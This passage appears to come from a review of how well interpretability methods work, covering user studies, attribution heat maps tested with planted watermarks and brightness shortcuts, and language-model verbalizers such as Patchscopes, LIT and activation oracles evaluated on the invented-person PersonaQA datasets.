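Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a median of 4, with or without the warning. Explanations lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale. The only lower median was 2, among warned participants who used TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", influences the prediction of a class.

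In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify the features a model used. They generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Where the legs were ambiguous, the animal's colour helped predict the class. The shape of its blocks also varied with the class but added no information in the ambiguous cases. The background was irrelevant. Because the pictures were synthetic, the experimenters could change one feature at a time and check which ones the model used. Changing the legs flipped 42 per cent of the model's predictions, colour 7 per cent, shape 4 per cent and background under 3 per cent.

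Participants then judged five features as relevant or irrelevant. One group saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the model's output, with no explanation. Another saw *counterfactuals*, in which an image gradually changes so that the model's answer changes too. A third saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the model's activations.

| Percentage of correct answers | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
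|---|---|---|---|
| All five features | 81 | 85 | 32 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59 | 82 | 32 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96 | 79 | 19 |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals made the colour easier to find, but they also altered the background very slightly, and some participants took this as evidence that the model used the background. The concept group did worse than chance. Many of its members expected the algorithm to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time, but it didn't. In all three groups, people who expected a relevant colour to separate the animals perfectly tended to miss it, because there were blue animals of both kinds.

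Invented animals have an advantage over ordinary photographs because people can classify photographs without the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which participants often classified images well despite poorly placed heat maps, presumably because they could recognise the objects themselves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions with uninformative explanations than with none.

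### A watermark on cats and dogs

The earlier experiments mostly compared a model that relied on a mark with one trained on images without it. *Feature salience* adds a model trained on images where the mark is just as common but does not help predict the class. The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and a translucent watermark of a logo and some text. In the confounded version of the dataset, 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs have the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each do, and the third version has no watermark.

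The experimenters trained 25 small neural networks on each version (five random splits of the images, each with five random starting points) and tested every network on all three versions. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
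|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the confounded models use the watermark. They score 0.92, the best in the table, when the watermark predicts the class, and 0.79 when it doesn't. They do better on images without any watermark than on balanced ones, which makes sense because the score measures ranking. If no image has a watermark, every animal looks more like a cat to the models, which hardly changes their order. In the balanced set, the watermark moves some cats above some dogs in the ranking.

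Next, the experimenters made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and produced heat maps for both with five attribution methods. They took the absolute value of every score, so that evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat" counted alike. Their measure is the *relative importance in the watermarked area* (RIW):

RIW = average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area ÷ average importance of a pixel in the whole image

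An RIW of 1 means the area is no more important than the rest of the image, and an RIW of 2 means its pixels are twice as important as average. The watermark covers 12 per cent of the image, so at an RIW of 2 it receives about 24 per cent of the total importance.

Several hypotheses about what drives importance predict different results:

- If it is *informativeness*, the confounded models should have the highest RIW.
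- If it is also *suppression*, the balanced models should come close behind, since they may use the watermark to clean up the pixels it covers.
- If it is *novelty*, RIW should be high only for models that never saw a watermark in training.
- If it is *salience*, meaning that the watermark is bright and has sharp edges, RIW should be high in all three groups whenever the watermark is there.

A fifth possibility is some other explanation, or a mixture of these. The average RIW on watermarked test images was as follows.

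| Method | Confounded models | Balanced models | No-watermark models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (ignores the model) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On the same images without the watermark, every average was between 1.0 and 1.2. Adding the watermark therefore raised the importance of its area in all three groups, including the models that had learned nothing from it. With the three groups pooled, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW (R²), depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2 or 3 per cent.

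The low figure somewhat understates the effect of training because it includes images without a watermark, where training could hardly make a difference. Among watermarked images alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the watermark's link to the class explains very roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the variation. Every method gave the watermark more importance in the confounded models than in the balanced ones, and with so many images the difference was highly significant. But a reader cannot tell from a single heat map with an RIW of 1.8 which kind of model produced it.

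The no-watermark models had the highest scores, so novelty also affects the scores. The attribution methods may be correct here, since they should register whatever affects the output, and the table of test scores shows that unfamiliar watermarks do disturb these models. Their AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) interprets a similar result this way. After planting coughs in recordings of emotional speech, it found that explanations located the cough well in a model that relied on it. They also gave the cough some importance in a model trained without coughs, whose scores the cough probably affected a little. Comparing the confounded and balanced models avoids the effect of novelty, because both had seen the watermark equally often.

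### Edges and brightness

The last row of the RIW table comes from a Laplace filter, which subtracts each pixel from its neighbours and so highlights edges. The filter takes only the image as input, yet on the balanced models its RIW matches or is close to that of most attribution methods. Scoring methods by how much of the watermark they highlight would therefore make the filter look like a good explanation of a model it doesn't use.

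To test whether edges or brightness mattered more, the experimenters reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. This didn't change how the pictures looked or how strong their edges were, and models trained on the reversed code performed about as well. Some heat maps still changed, so they appear to depend on more than what the model had learned about the picture. For Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area in all three groups. Integrated Gradients changed in the same way for the confounded and balanced models. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

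The formulas are part of the reason. Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and a reference image, which is all zeros by default. In the usual encoding zero is black, so a black pixel gets no importance however the model uses it, while a bright watermark gets a large multiplier. If the encoding is reversed, the reference is white and dark pixels get the larger multipliers.

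A second experiment in *Feature salience* used the brightness of the whole picture, instead of a watermark, as the confounder. Its 30,000 photographs showed either animals or vehicles. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter, so a model could tell the class from any unusual brightness. In the balanced version, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter brighter. For models trained on the confounded version, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, a larger drop than with the watermark.

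The images were stored as hue, lightness and saturation, and the experiment measured the importance of the lightness channel relative to the average of the three. Darkness and brightness were equally informative, since one indicated animals and the other vehicles. A method that tracked information should therefore have given lightness more importance in both dark and bright images for the confounded models. Four of the five methods gave it more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the model had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright images for the confounded models and showed no noticeable change for the other two groups of models, as expected if the method reflects what a model has learned. However, deconvolution did no better than the other methods on the watermark.

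### The horse and the tag again

These results affect how to read the heat map of the horse classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues made famous. The heat map came from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes a model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. *Feature salience* tested two variants of LRP with the settings from the 2019 work. Both highlight a watermark whether or not it helps the model, so a heat map that highlights a copyright tag is weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

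The conclusion about the horse classifier still holds because image edits support it independently of the heat map. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the classifier's answer, and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the classifier used the tag. The heat map helped the researchers choose what to cut, but it's unclear whether it highlighted the tag because the classifier used it or because the tag was easy to see. Visibility is therefore a confounder in the evaluation. The tag was both easy to see and informative, so a method that responds only to visibility would appear to have found the shortcut.

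Two other findings from 2019 suggest that LRP didn't highlight the tag only because it was easy to see. The researchers compared the horse classifier, an older type of model called a Fisher vector model, with a deep neural network trained for the same task. On the same kind of picture, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag left the network's answer virtually unchanged. If LRP simply highlighted whatever stood out, both maps should have shown the tag. However, this comparison rests on selected examples, and the two models are so different that LRP needs different rules for them.

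Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that, for aeroplanes, the neural network partly relied on the padding that filled out non-square pictures. This padding was mostly plain blue and much less noticeable than a watermark. They had missed it when inspecting heat maps by eye, and discovered it by grouping maps from the whole dataset into clusters. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Patterns across many maps may therefore carry information that a single map doesn't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) takes this further by dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance over a whole dataset and comparing the ranks across sets of three models. A feature that is merely visible should rank high for all three models, so a difference in its rank is more informative than a high score.

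### How far the result reaches

*Feature salience* tested five methods that pass signals back through the network. It did not test methods that hide parts of an image and record how the output changes, such as the version of SHAP that did well on the chest X-rays. Taking absolute values also discards the sign of the importance scores, which might have helped distinguish the models. The watermark should consistently push a confounded model towards "dog", but it should not consistently push a balanced model towards either class. Maps that keep the sign might show this difference even if the amount of importance is the same.

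The models were small networks with three convolutional layers, and the watermark was large and up to 80 per cent opaque. The experimenters kept each method's default settings, as most users would. They acknowledge that they did not control the information in the animals themselves, which may have received as much importance as the watermark in some images.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, found related problems with a broader range of tasks. It tested sixteen attribution methods on small synthetic images in which the model has to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks. One task is linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the pixels can solve it, and the other three are nonlinear. In the first nonlinear task, the figure multiplies the background instead of adding to it. In the second, the figure can appear anywhere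 and in four orientations. The third is an exclusive-or task in which every image contains both figures. In one class, both are lighter or both are darker than the background, and in the other, one is lighter and one is darker. Neither figure predicts the class by itself, just as neither coin did in the earlier example, but the benchmark counts both as important because it defines importance by how the images were generated.

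The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or an ordinary photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel next to the figure contains information about the noise underneath the figure and can serve as a suppressor. As Clark and colleagues expected, most methods assigned more importance to the wrong pixels when the background was smooth. Two methods designed to deal with suppressors did well on the linear task, but less well when the figures could move. The quality of the importance maps also varied widely between types of model that solved the task about equally well, and no method was best in every case.

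On smooth backgrounds, an edge filter located the figures in the movable and exclusive-or tasks better than nearly all the methods. A figure with clear outlines on a blurred background is easy to find without a model, so a good score on these images is poor evidence that a method used information from the model. Clark and colleagues urge caution about the movable figures, which they had to make very prominent before the models could learn the task.

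More recent experiments show that some methods do track a model's reliance on a planted shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at four rates and measured how much importance its method gave to the real concepts in the image. This importance fell along with the model's accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Measuring the importance of the original content instead of the shortcut avoids some of the problems with the shortcut's visibility.

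*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studied classifiers that take both an image and a text, and substituted other inputs to estimate how much each of the two contributes. A planted marker in the image raised the image's share from 40 to 75 per cent on a handwritten-digit task. With a strict threshold, the method flagged every image shortcut in the test and 74 per cent of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But the false-alarm test used inputs that contained no marker, so it doesn't show whether the method would wrongly flag a visible marker that the model ignores, which is the case that caused the trouble with cats and dogs.

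The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of explanation method. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested heat maps for detectors of AI-made images. To pass, a method had to beat the best trivial control under more than one way of altering the picture. No method passed on a detector that classified 96 of 100 edited frames as real, but most of the same methods passed on a better detector.

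## Language models trained on invented people

In the image experiments, researchers planted a mark and checked whether a heat map found it. Li and colleagues instead planted facts in a target language model by training it on texts about invented people, then asked verbalizers about those people. Because the people exist only in these texts, the experimenters could decide which facts the target model would learn and whether those facts could be guessed from a person's name.

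The dataset is called PersonaQA. The paper, listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tests two verbalizers, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT).

### How the two verbalizers work

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The Llama model that Li and colleagues mostly used has 32 layers. Each layer computes new activations for every token, using that token and the ones before it. Patchscopes and LIT copy the target model's activations partway through this process and insert them into a second model, which answers in words.

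Patchscopes needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a general recipe, which works like this for Mohammad Aziz's favourite food:

1. Run the target model on "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and copy the last token's activations at one layer.
2. Give the verbalizer an unfinished sentence with a placeholder, "The favorite food of x".
3. While the verbalizer processes the sentence, replace the activations of "x" at one layer with the copied ones.
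4. Let the verbalizer carry on from that layer and read what it writes.

The verbalizer never receives the original sentence, but its own layers can still contribute to the answer. If the copied activations carry little more than the word "Italy", the verbalizer can still complete "The capital of x is" with "Rome" because its remaining layers supply the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the replacement can add information, so they describe the method as showing what the verbalizer can decode with the help of that computation.

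LIT trains the verbalizer for the job. An ordinary model has never had to interpret middle-layer activations in place of a word, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents training as the remedy for this mismatch. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, built the training examples as follows:

1. Put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" in front of an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?", and run the target model on both.
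2. Have another language model write a question and answer about the resulting behaviour, for instance "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
3. Copy the activations of a whole stretch of tokens at layer 15 and insert them at the bottom of a copy of the target model, followed by the written question.
4. Train this copy to produce the written answer.

They made 16,732 examples. The verbalizer could take a shortcut by reading the instruction from the activations of the instruction's tokens, so in some examples they withheld those activations and supplied only the activations of the text that followed, which still carry traces of the instruction.

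This prevents direct copying, but the answer still depends on something in the target model's prompt. LIT is therefore training in recovering what a prompt contained, which is a different task from reporting a fact that the target model learned weeks earlier and that the prompt does not mention.

### Fact questions that the text already answers

Both methods had done well on questions about well-known facts. In a typical item, the method is given activations from a phrase such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and asked for the country's currency. Pan and colleagues reported an average of 70 per cent for LIT across six kinds of question, against 32 per cent for Patchscopes and 38 per cent for a probe. They took the probe's scores from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had measured them on an older model, so the LIT and probe scores come from different target models.

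Li and colleagues gave Llama the phrase and the question as ordinary text to test how many questions a model could answer from the phrase alone, which neither comparison shows. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared among the first 20 tokens. For the verbalizers, they averaged the scores over the target model's first 15 layers.

| Percentage correct | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
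|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 82 | 79 | 31 |
| Country of a food | 58 | 45 | 21 |
| Athlete's position | 59 | 66 | 41 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 84 | 73 |
| Maker of a product | 67 | 67 | 32 |
| Constellation of a star | 43 | 41 | 28 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 38 |

With Mistral's Ministral, a model of similar size, the averages were 68 per cent for text only, 61 for LIT and 27 for Patchscopes. LIT's lead on the two questions about athletes was statistically significant with Llama. But LIT learns to answer briefly, while a chat model may use up its 20 tokens before answering, so the lead doesn't necessarily come from the activations.

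The Patchscopes figures also warrant some caution, because the method's average rose from 38 to 49 per cent when Li and colleagues ran the same Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors.

Equal scores do not show that LIT answers from the text. LIT has no direct access to the phrase, so it could answer from the text only if the activations preserved the phrase well enough. To test whether they did, Li and colleagues trained additional models to reconstruct input text from layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a public collection.

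Text reconstructed from the activations of every token was almost verbatim, with a BLEU score of 95 out of 100. BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences. Text reconstructed from a single token's activations scored at most 13, though it often had a similar structure to the original. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model that received no activations. This model averaged 64 per cent with the text reconstructed from all tokens, the same as LIT, and 31 per cent with the better of the two single-token reconstructions, somewhat below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question, one for every layer of the verbalizer. When Li and colleagues limited it to one source layer and one insertion point, it averaged about 10 per cent.

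The paper's claim that text inversion always beat verbalization once both used a single layer slightly overstates its results. LIT, the verbalization method, still led on athletes' positions (68 to 58 per cent) and sports (83 to 76). More importantly, the experiment shows only that a verbalizer could get these scores by recovering the phrase and answering from its own knowledge. The old questions cannot show whether it does.

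The wording of the question also affects the answer. When Li and colleagues asked LIT about the New Zealand coin and added that the currency "must be" the shekel, LIT's answer confirmed that it was. When they suggested the forint more tentatively, LIT's answer corrected the suggestion. An answer may therefore depend on the activations, the verbalizer's training and how the question is worded.

### One person in three datasets

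To separate these sources, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target model had learned and the verbalizer had not. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet invent 72 people, each with a name and six attributes: country of origin and favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama to predict each next token in these texts, going through them ten times.

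They did this separately for three versions of the dataset, called PersonaQA, PersonaQA-Shuffled and PersonaQA-Fantasy. Mohammad Aziz appears in the original and shuffled versions. He isn't in the fantasy version, so this section uses someone from that version as the example instead.

| | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country | Pakistan | France | Veloria |
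| Drink | Kashmiri chai | Pisco sour | High Mountain Martini |
| Music | Classical | Alternative rock | Melodic Fusion |
| Sport | Cricket | Skiing | Zephyrball |
| Board game | Scrabble | Ticket to Ride | Lexical Read |

In the original version, the name suggests the country, and the attributes also suggest one another. A verbalizer that actually read "Pakistan" from the target model could then guess biryani and cricket, so one successful reading might look like three.

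Shuffling breaks both links. The shuffled Aziz comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and a South American cocktail, so even knowing his country would not help predict the rest. Guesses based on his name would be the same as before, but they are now usually wrong. The shuffled version keeps the familiar vocabulary and the base rates (how common each answer is).

Some answers may also be more common than others in Gravos Brixuna's fantasy world, but a verbalizer that has never encountered the word "Zephyrball" can't use those base rates to guess it. Some phrases, like "High Mountain Martini", do contain ordinary words. A verbalizer might well guess a martini, but it would be unlikely to produce the whole phrase.

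In every version, the target model receives only "My name is" followed by the name, a sentence that did not appear in its training texts. The verbalizer, which was not trained on the biographies, receives the target model's activations and completes a phrase such as "The favorite food of x".

PersonaQA tests whether a verbalizer can report something that neither the input text nor its own training contains. Li and colleagues treat a correct answer as privileged information, a term from philosophy for knowledge of someone's state that others cannot observe directly. But by their own definition, information is privileged only if prompting the target model would not reveal it, and prompting does reveal these facts. The test therefore measures a more modest ability, though a verbalizer that lacks it is unlikely to uncover what a model does not reveal when prompted.

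### What shuffling did to the scores

All scores for the fantasy version were zero. The results for the other two versions, again with Llama, were as follows.

| Percentage correct | Text only, original | Text only, shuffled | LIT, original | LIT, shuffled | Patchscopes, original | Patchscopes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 36 | 2 | 72 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Food | 13 | 0 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
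| Drink | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Music | 9 | 2 | 33 | 6 | 37 | 10 |
| Sport | 22 | 3 | 29 | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| Board game | 11 | 0 | 42 | 1 | 42 | 27 |

On the original version, LIT named the country for 72 per cent of the people, twice as often as a model with only the text, but after shuffling it scored 3 per cent. A researcher who saw only the first result could reasonably conclude that LIT had read something from the target model.

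Ministral is a starker example of the same problem. LIT named the original country every time, while the text-only model did so only 3 per cent of the time, mostly because it declined to answer or ran past the 20-token limit. A text-only baseline can therefore be far too low, since it depends on how often a chat model offers a guess as well as on its ability. Shuffling the facts, which cut LIT's score to 1 per cent, is a test that doesn't depend on finding a model that guesses well.

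Li and colleagues checked whether LIT's low scores on the shuffled version meant that it was producing nonsense. They compared its answers with the original facts instead of the shuffled ones the target model had learned. LIT named the original country 94 per cent of the time. Given the activations of a model trained on texts about a French Mohammad Aziz, for example, it would typically still answer "Pakistan".

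This 94 per cent is higher than the 72 per cent LIT scored when the target model had learned the original facts. The difference may only be variation between two training runs, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the earlier score came from what the target model had learned.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison. They took the target model that had learned the original facts and scored the verbalizers' answers against the shuffled facts, which this model had never seen. If a verbalizer reads facts from the target model, it should score lower here than with the model that had learned the shuffled facts. LIT scored 3 per cent on country with both models. Patchscopes scored 24 per cent on sport with the model that had learned the shuffled facts and 22 per cent with the one that hadn't, and it scored 27 per cent on board games with both.

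Learning the shuffled facts made almost no difference to the output. With 72 people, a real gain of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed, but the names had a much larger effect than that.

### Thirty-two chances to be right

Patchscopes scored significantly better than the text-only model for sport and board games on the shuffled version, possibly because of how its answers were counted. Li and colleagues inserted each copied activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn, which gave 32 outputs, and counted the question as correct if any of them contained the answer.

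The rule is very generous when there are few possible answers. Suppose there are ten equally common ones and each output names one of them at random. A single output is right 10 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of 32 is right is

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97 per cent.

Many real outputs repeat each other and some make no sense, so they are not independent guesses. If the outputs for a question mention *k* different answers out of ten equally common ones, the score from luck is *k* times 10 per cent, so mentioning two or three well-known board games would be enough to reach the observed 27 per cent.

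Li and colleagues imitated the procedure without any activations. They asked an ordinary Llama model each question 32 times with different random seeds, again counting a question as correct if any answer was right. The model scored 19 per cent for both sport and board games, against 24 and 27 for Patchscopes. Both methods got almost nothing right for food and drink. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to the chat model's long-winded answers. The comparison with the target model that had never learned the shuffled facts supports their argument more directly, since Patchscopes did about as well on that model.

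The same scoring rule affects the original evidence for Patchscopes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared it with a probe on twelve kinds of question and found it significantly better on six. On identifying a food's country of origin, Patchscopes scored 64 per cent and the probe scored 5 per cent. But Patchscopes was counted as correct if any insertion layer worked, while the probe gave only one answer. The probe also had fewer than 40 training examples in half of the tasks. Part of the difference may well be real, but these scores cannot show how much.

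### Giving the verbalizer the facts

A verbalizer might fail on the fantasy version simply because it was never trained on words like "Zephyrball". Li and colleagues therefore made a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten different answers for each attribute. They trained the target model on all 200 people. They trained the verbalizer on the biographies of 160 of them before its LIT training, then tested it on the other 40.

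They also trained a probe for each attribute on activations for the same 160 people. In another test, they kept the verbalizer that had learned about the fantasy world but took the activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not. "Informed" and "uninformed" in the table refer to the target model.

| Percentage correct | LIT, informed | Probe, informed | Patchscopes, informed | LIT, uninformed | Patchscopes, uninformed |
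|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Food | 25 | 38 | 35 | 45 | 38 |
| Drink | 33 | 30 | 33 | 28 | 34 |
| Music | 23 | 20 | 47 | 23 | 42 |
| Sport | 15 | 25 | 34 | 26 | 35 |
| Board game | 28 | 20 | 43 | 28 | 50 |
| Average | 24 | 25 | 35 | 27 | 37 |

LIT averaged 24 per cent with an informed target model, up from zero on the earlier fantasy version. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that verbalizers work only when they share the target model's knowledge. But the verbalizer had learned only the fantasy world's vocabulary and which answers were common there, not the favourite foods of the 40 people in the test, whom it had never read about. It may have improved because it could now put into words what it read from the target model, or only because it could now guess.

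The score expected from guessing depends on how evenly the answers were spread. If each attribute had ten equally common answers, a single guess would be right 10 per cent of the time. With 240 answers (40 people with six attributes each), the standard error of that rate would be about two percentage points if the answers were independent, so LIT's 24 per cent would be far too high for luck. But if an attribute had only five answers, or if a quarter of the people shared the most common one, guessing would score 20 or 25 per cent. The results don't include the score from always giving the most common answer, which could settle this. Patchscopes again had 32 attempts, so its 35 per cent is no evidence of reading, however the answers were spread.

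The uninformed target model provides a better control. It had not been trained on Veloria or Zephyrball, so there was nothing for the verbalizer to find, and Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. LIT averaged 27 per cent and Patchscopes 37 per cent, slightly more than with the informed model.

Zero is a strict standard, because a verbalizer that guesses when there is nothing to read might still read a fact that is there. LIT's training examples always have an answer, so it gets little practice in reporting that the activations don't contain one. The informed target model brought no improvement, which is more damaging, but this comparison also has a flaw. Li and colleagues describe the uninformed test as using names that the verbalizer knows, whereas the informed test used people who were new to it. With names it knew, the verbalizer could recover the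 name from the activations and supply the facts itself, which would raise the uninformed scores.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the verbalizer fixed and changing only the target model. It uses the shuffled facts and Patchscopes with a single insertion, taking each of the target model's first ten layers in turn and inserting into the same layer of the verbalizer. An ordinary Llama verbalizer got 1 to 3 per cent of answers right when the target model had not learned the facts, and 2 to 3 per cent when it had. When both models had learned the facts, the score was 31 to 35 per cent for the first seven layers, then fell to 19 per cent by the tenth.

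The score is high even at layer 1, where the target model has barely processed the name and can hardly have retrieved the person's favourite food. The verbalizer still has 31 layers left, in which it can look up the food itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned about this kind of added computation.

It matters less that the verbalizer adds facts if it is an exact copy of the target model, as it often is when researchers use Patchscopes. The target model has also learned any fact the copy adds, so the answer is correct about the model even though the activations did not contain that fact. But someone could get the same fact by asking the target model.

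### Is the fact missing, or can't the verbalizer read it?

The shuffled results show that the names largely determined the answers. They don't show why the verbalizers failed to report the shuffled facts, and the possible reasons have quite different implications for building a better verbalizer.

The target model may never have learned the facts. Li and colleagues' sentence-completion check largely rules this out for the fantasy version, because the target model got between 50 and 92 per cent of the answers right, depending on the attribute. For shuffled facts, the best evidence comes from *Activation Oracles*, which tested later verbalizers on a rebuilt dataset. Its target models answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

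The target model may have learned a fact that is absent from the activations the verbalizer receives. The model's weights store Aziz's favourite food, but the model may retrieve it only when the text turns to food, not while it processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz". In that case, no verbalizer could recover the fact from those activations.

An experiment in the opposite direction gives this some support. Li and colleagues gave the target model a description of a person from the shuffled version that included the country and favourites but not the name, and ended with "Their name is". The verbalizer had learned only the original facts, so it could not have worked out the name by itself. It still produced part of the right name from the last two layers in 14 per cent of cases. When the target model had not learned the shuffled facts either, the score was zero.

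Here, some information that only the target model had learned did reach the verbalizer, but never the full name. Li and colleagues explain that the target model's final layers already contained the first name because the model was about to write it. Without the words "Their name is", the score was zero. The facts may therefore enter the activations only when the text prompts for them, and "My name is Mohammad Aziz" does not prompt for a favourite food.

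The activations may also contain the fact in a form the verbalizer cannot use. This is especially likely in the fantasy version, whose words are unfamiliar, so a score of zero there is weak evidence that the fact is missing. The shuffled version is a fairer test of reading, because every verbalizer can write "France".

When LIT answers "Pakistan", it may be guessing from the name, as Li and colleagues conclude. An explanation more favorable to LIT is that it may be reading an old association that is still active in the target model. Before it was trained on the biographies, the target model was an ordinary Llama model that already associated names like Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan. Training on texts about a French Aziz may not have erased that association. Both models began as Llama and share the association, so LIT would give the same answer either way.

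A verbalizer from another model family, with different associations, could help to separate these explanations. Li and colleagues tried Ministral as the verbalizer for Llama's activations, but LIT scored only between 0 and 20 per cent on the older fact questions. For a text about paella in the Balearic Islands, it gave the dish's country of origin as Japan. They acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate, but this comparison is not yet possible.

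The probe was meant to test whether the activations contain the facts. Its only information about Veloria comes from its training examples, so Li and colleagues think its score of 25 per cent more likely came from the activations. But a probe can also learn from those examples which answers are common, and if some were common enough, it could score 25 per cent while ignoring the activations. Retraining the probe with the answers randomly reassigned among the people would measure this effect.

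A low score also would not show that the facts are absent. Each probe was trained on 160 people, perhaps 16 for each answer, with 4,096 activations per person. It used only the last token at layer 15 and trained for just five iterations. When prompted, the target model recalled 97 per cent of the sports in the larger fantasy dataset, but the probe found only 25 per cent. The missing facts could be in other layers, in a form that this probe could not detect, or absent from the activations until someone mentions sport. For country, the target model itself recalled only 20 per cent of the answers, so there was little for either the probe or LIT to find.

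The shuffled version has no comparable probe result. *Activation Oracles* reports that in its rebuilt version, often only three to five people shared an attribute, too few to train a probe. A more direct check would take activations from a sentence that the target model is about to complete correctly, such as one ending in "his favourite sport is". The final layer must contain the answer at that point, so a verbalizer that still output "cricket" for the shuffled Aziz would have failed to read a fact that was there.

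## Controls for methods that put activations into words

LIT learned only from questions about the instructions in a model's prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues kept LIT's basic method but trained on a much wider range of tasks. Their *activation oracles* are copies of the target model that learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, from Pan and colleagues' data (6 per cent of the examples)
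- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its tone is positive or whether a statement is true (about a third)
- exercises in predicting the words just before or just after the point where the activations came from (60 per cent)

LIT replaces a placeholder's activation with the target model's, whereas an oracle usually receives the sum of the two. If h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the target model's, the oracle continues from

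h + |h| × v / |v|

The target model's activation therefore always arrives at the same length as h, whichever layer it came from.

All the training activations came from the ordinary target model. In the most important tests, the oracle instead received activations from *fine-tuned* copies, which had been trained further on new material that the oracle never saw and the test prompts don't mention. The oracle therefore can't answer questions about this material from knowledge it shares with the target model, as LIT may have done when it answered "Pakistan".

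### Facts the oracle never saw

One of these tests was a rebuilt PersonaQA-Shuffled with 100 invented people. Karvonen and colleagues shuffled each attribute so that nobody got their own entry back, which makes a guess based on the name even less likely to succeed than after an ordinary shuffle. (Someone else's entry can still match. In the paper's illustration, Ahmed Hassan likes Arabic pop both before and after the shuffle.)

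Untrained copies of the open models named the right attribute about 5 per cent of the time when given the activations from "My name is" followed by a name. Fully trained oracles reached about 14 per cent for the open models and 35 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. More varied training helped the open models but made no clear difference for Haiku. Haiku's oracle also received the activations in a different way.

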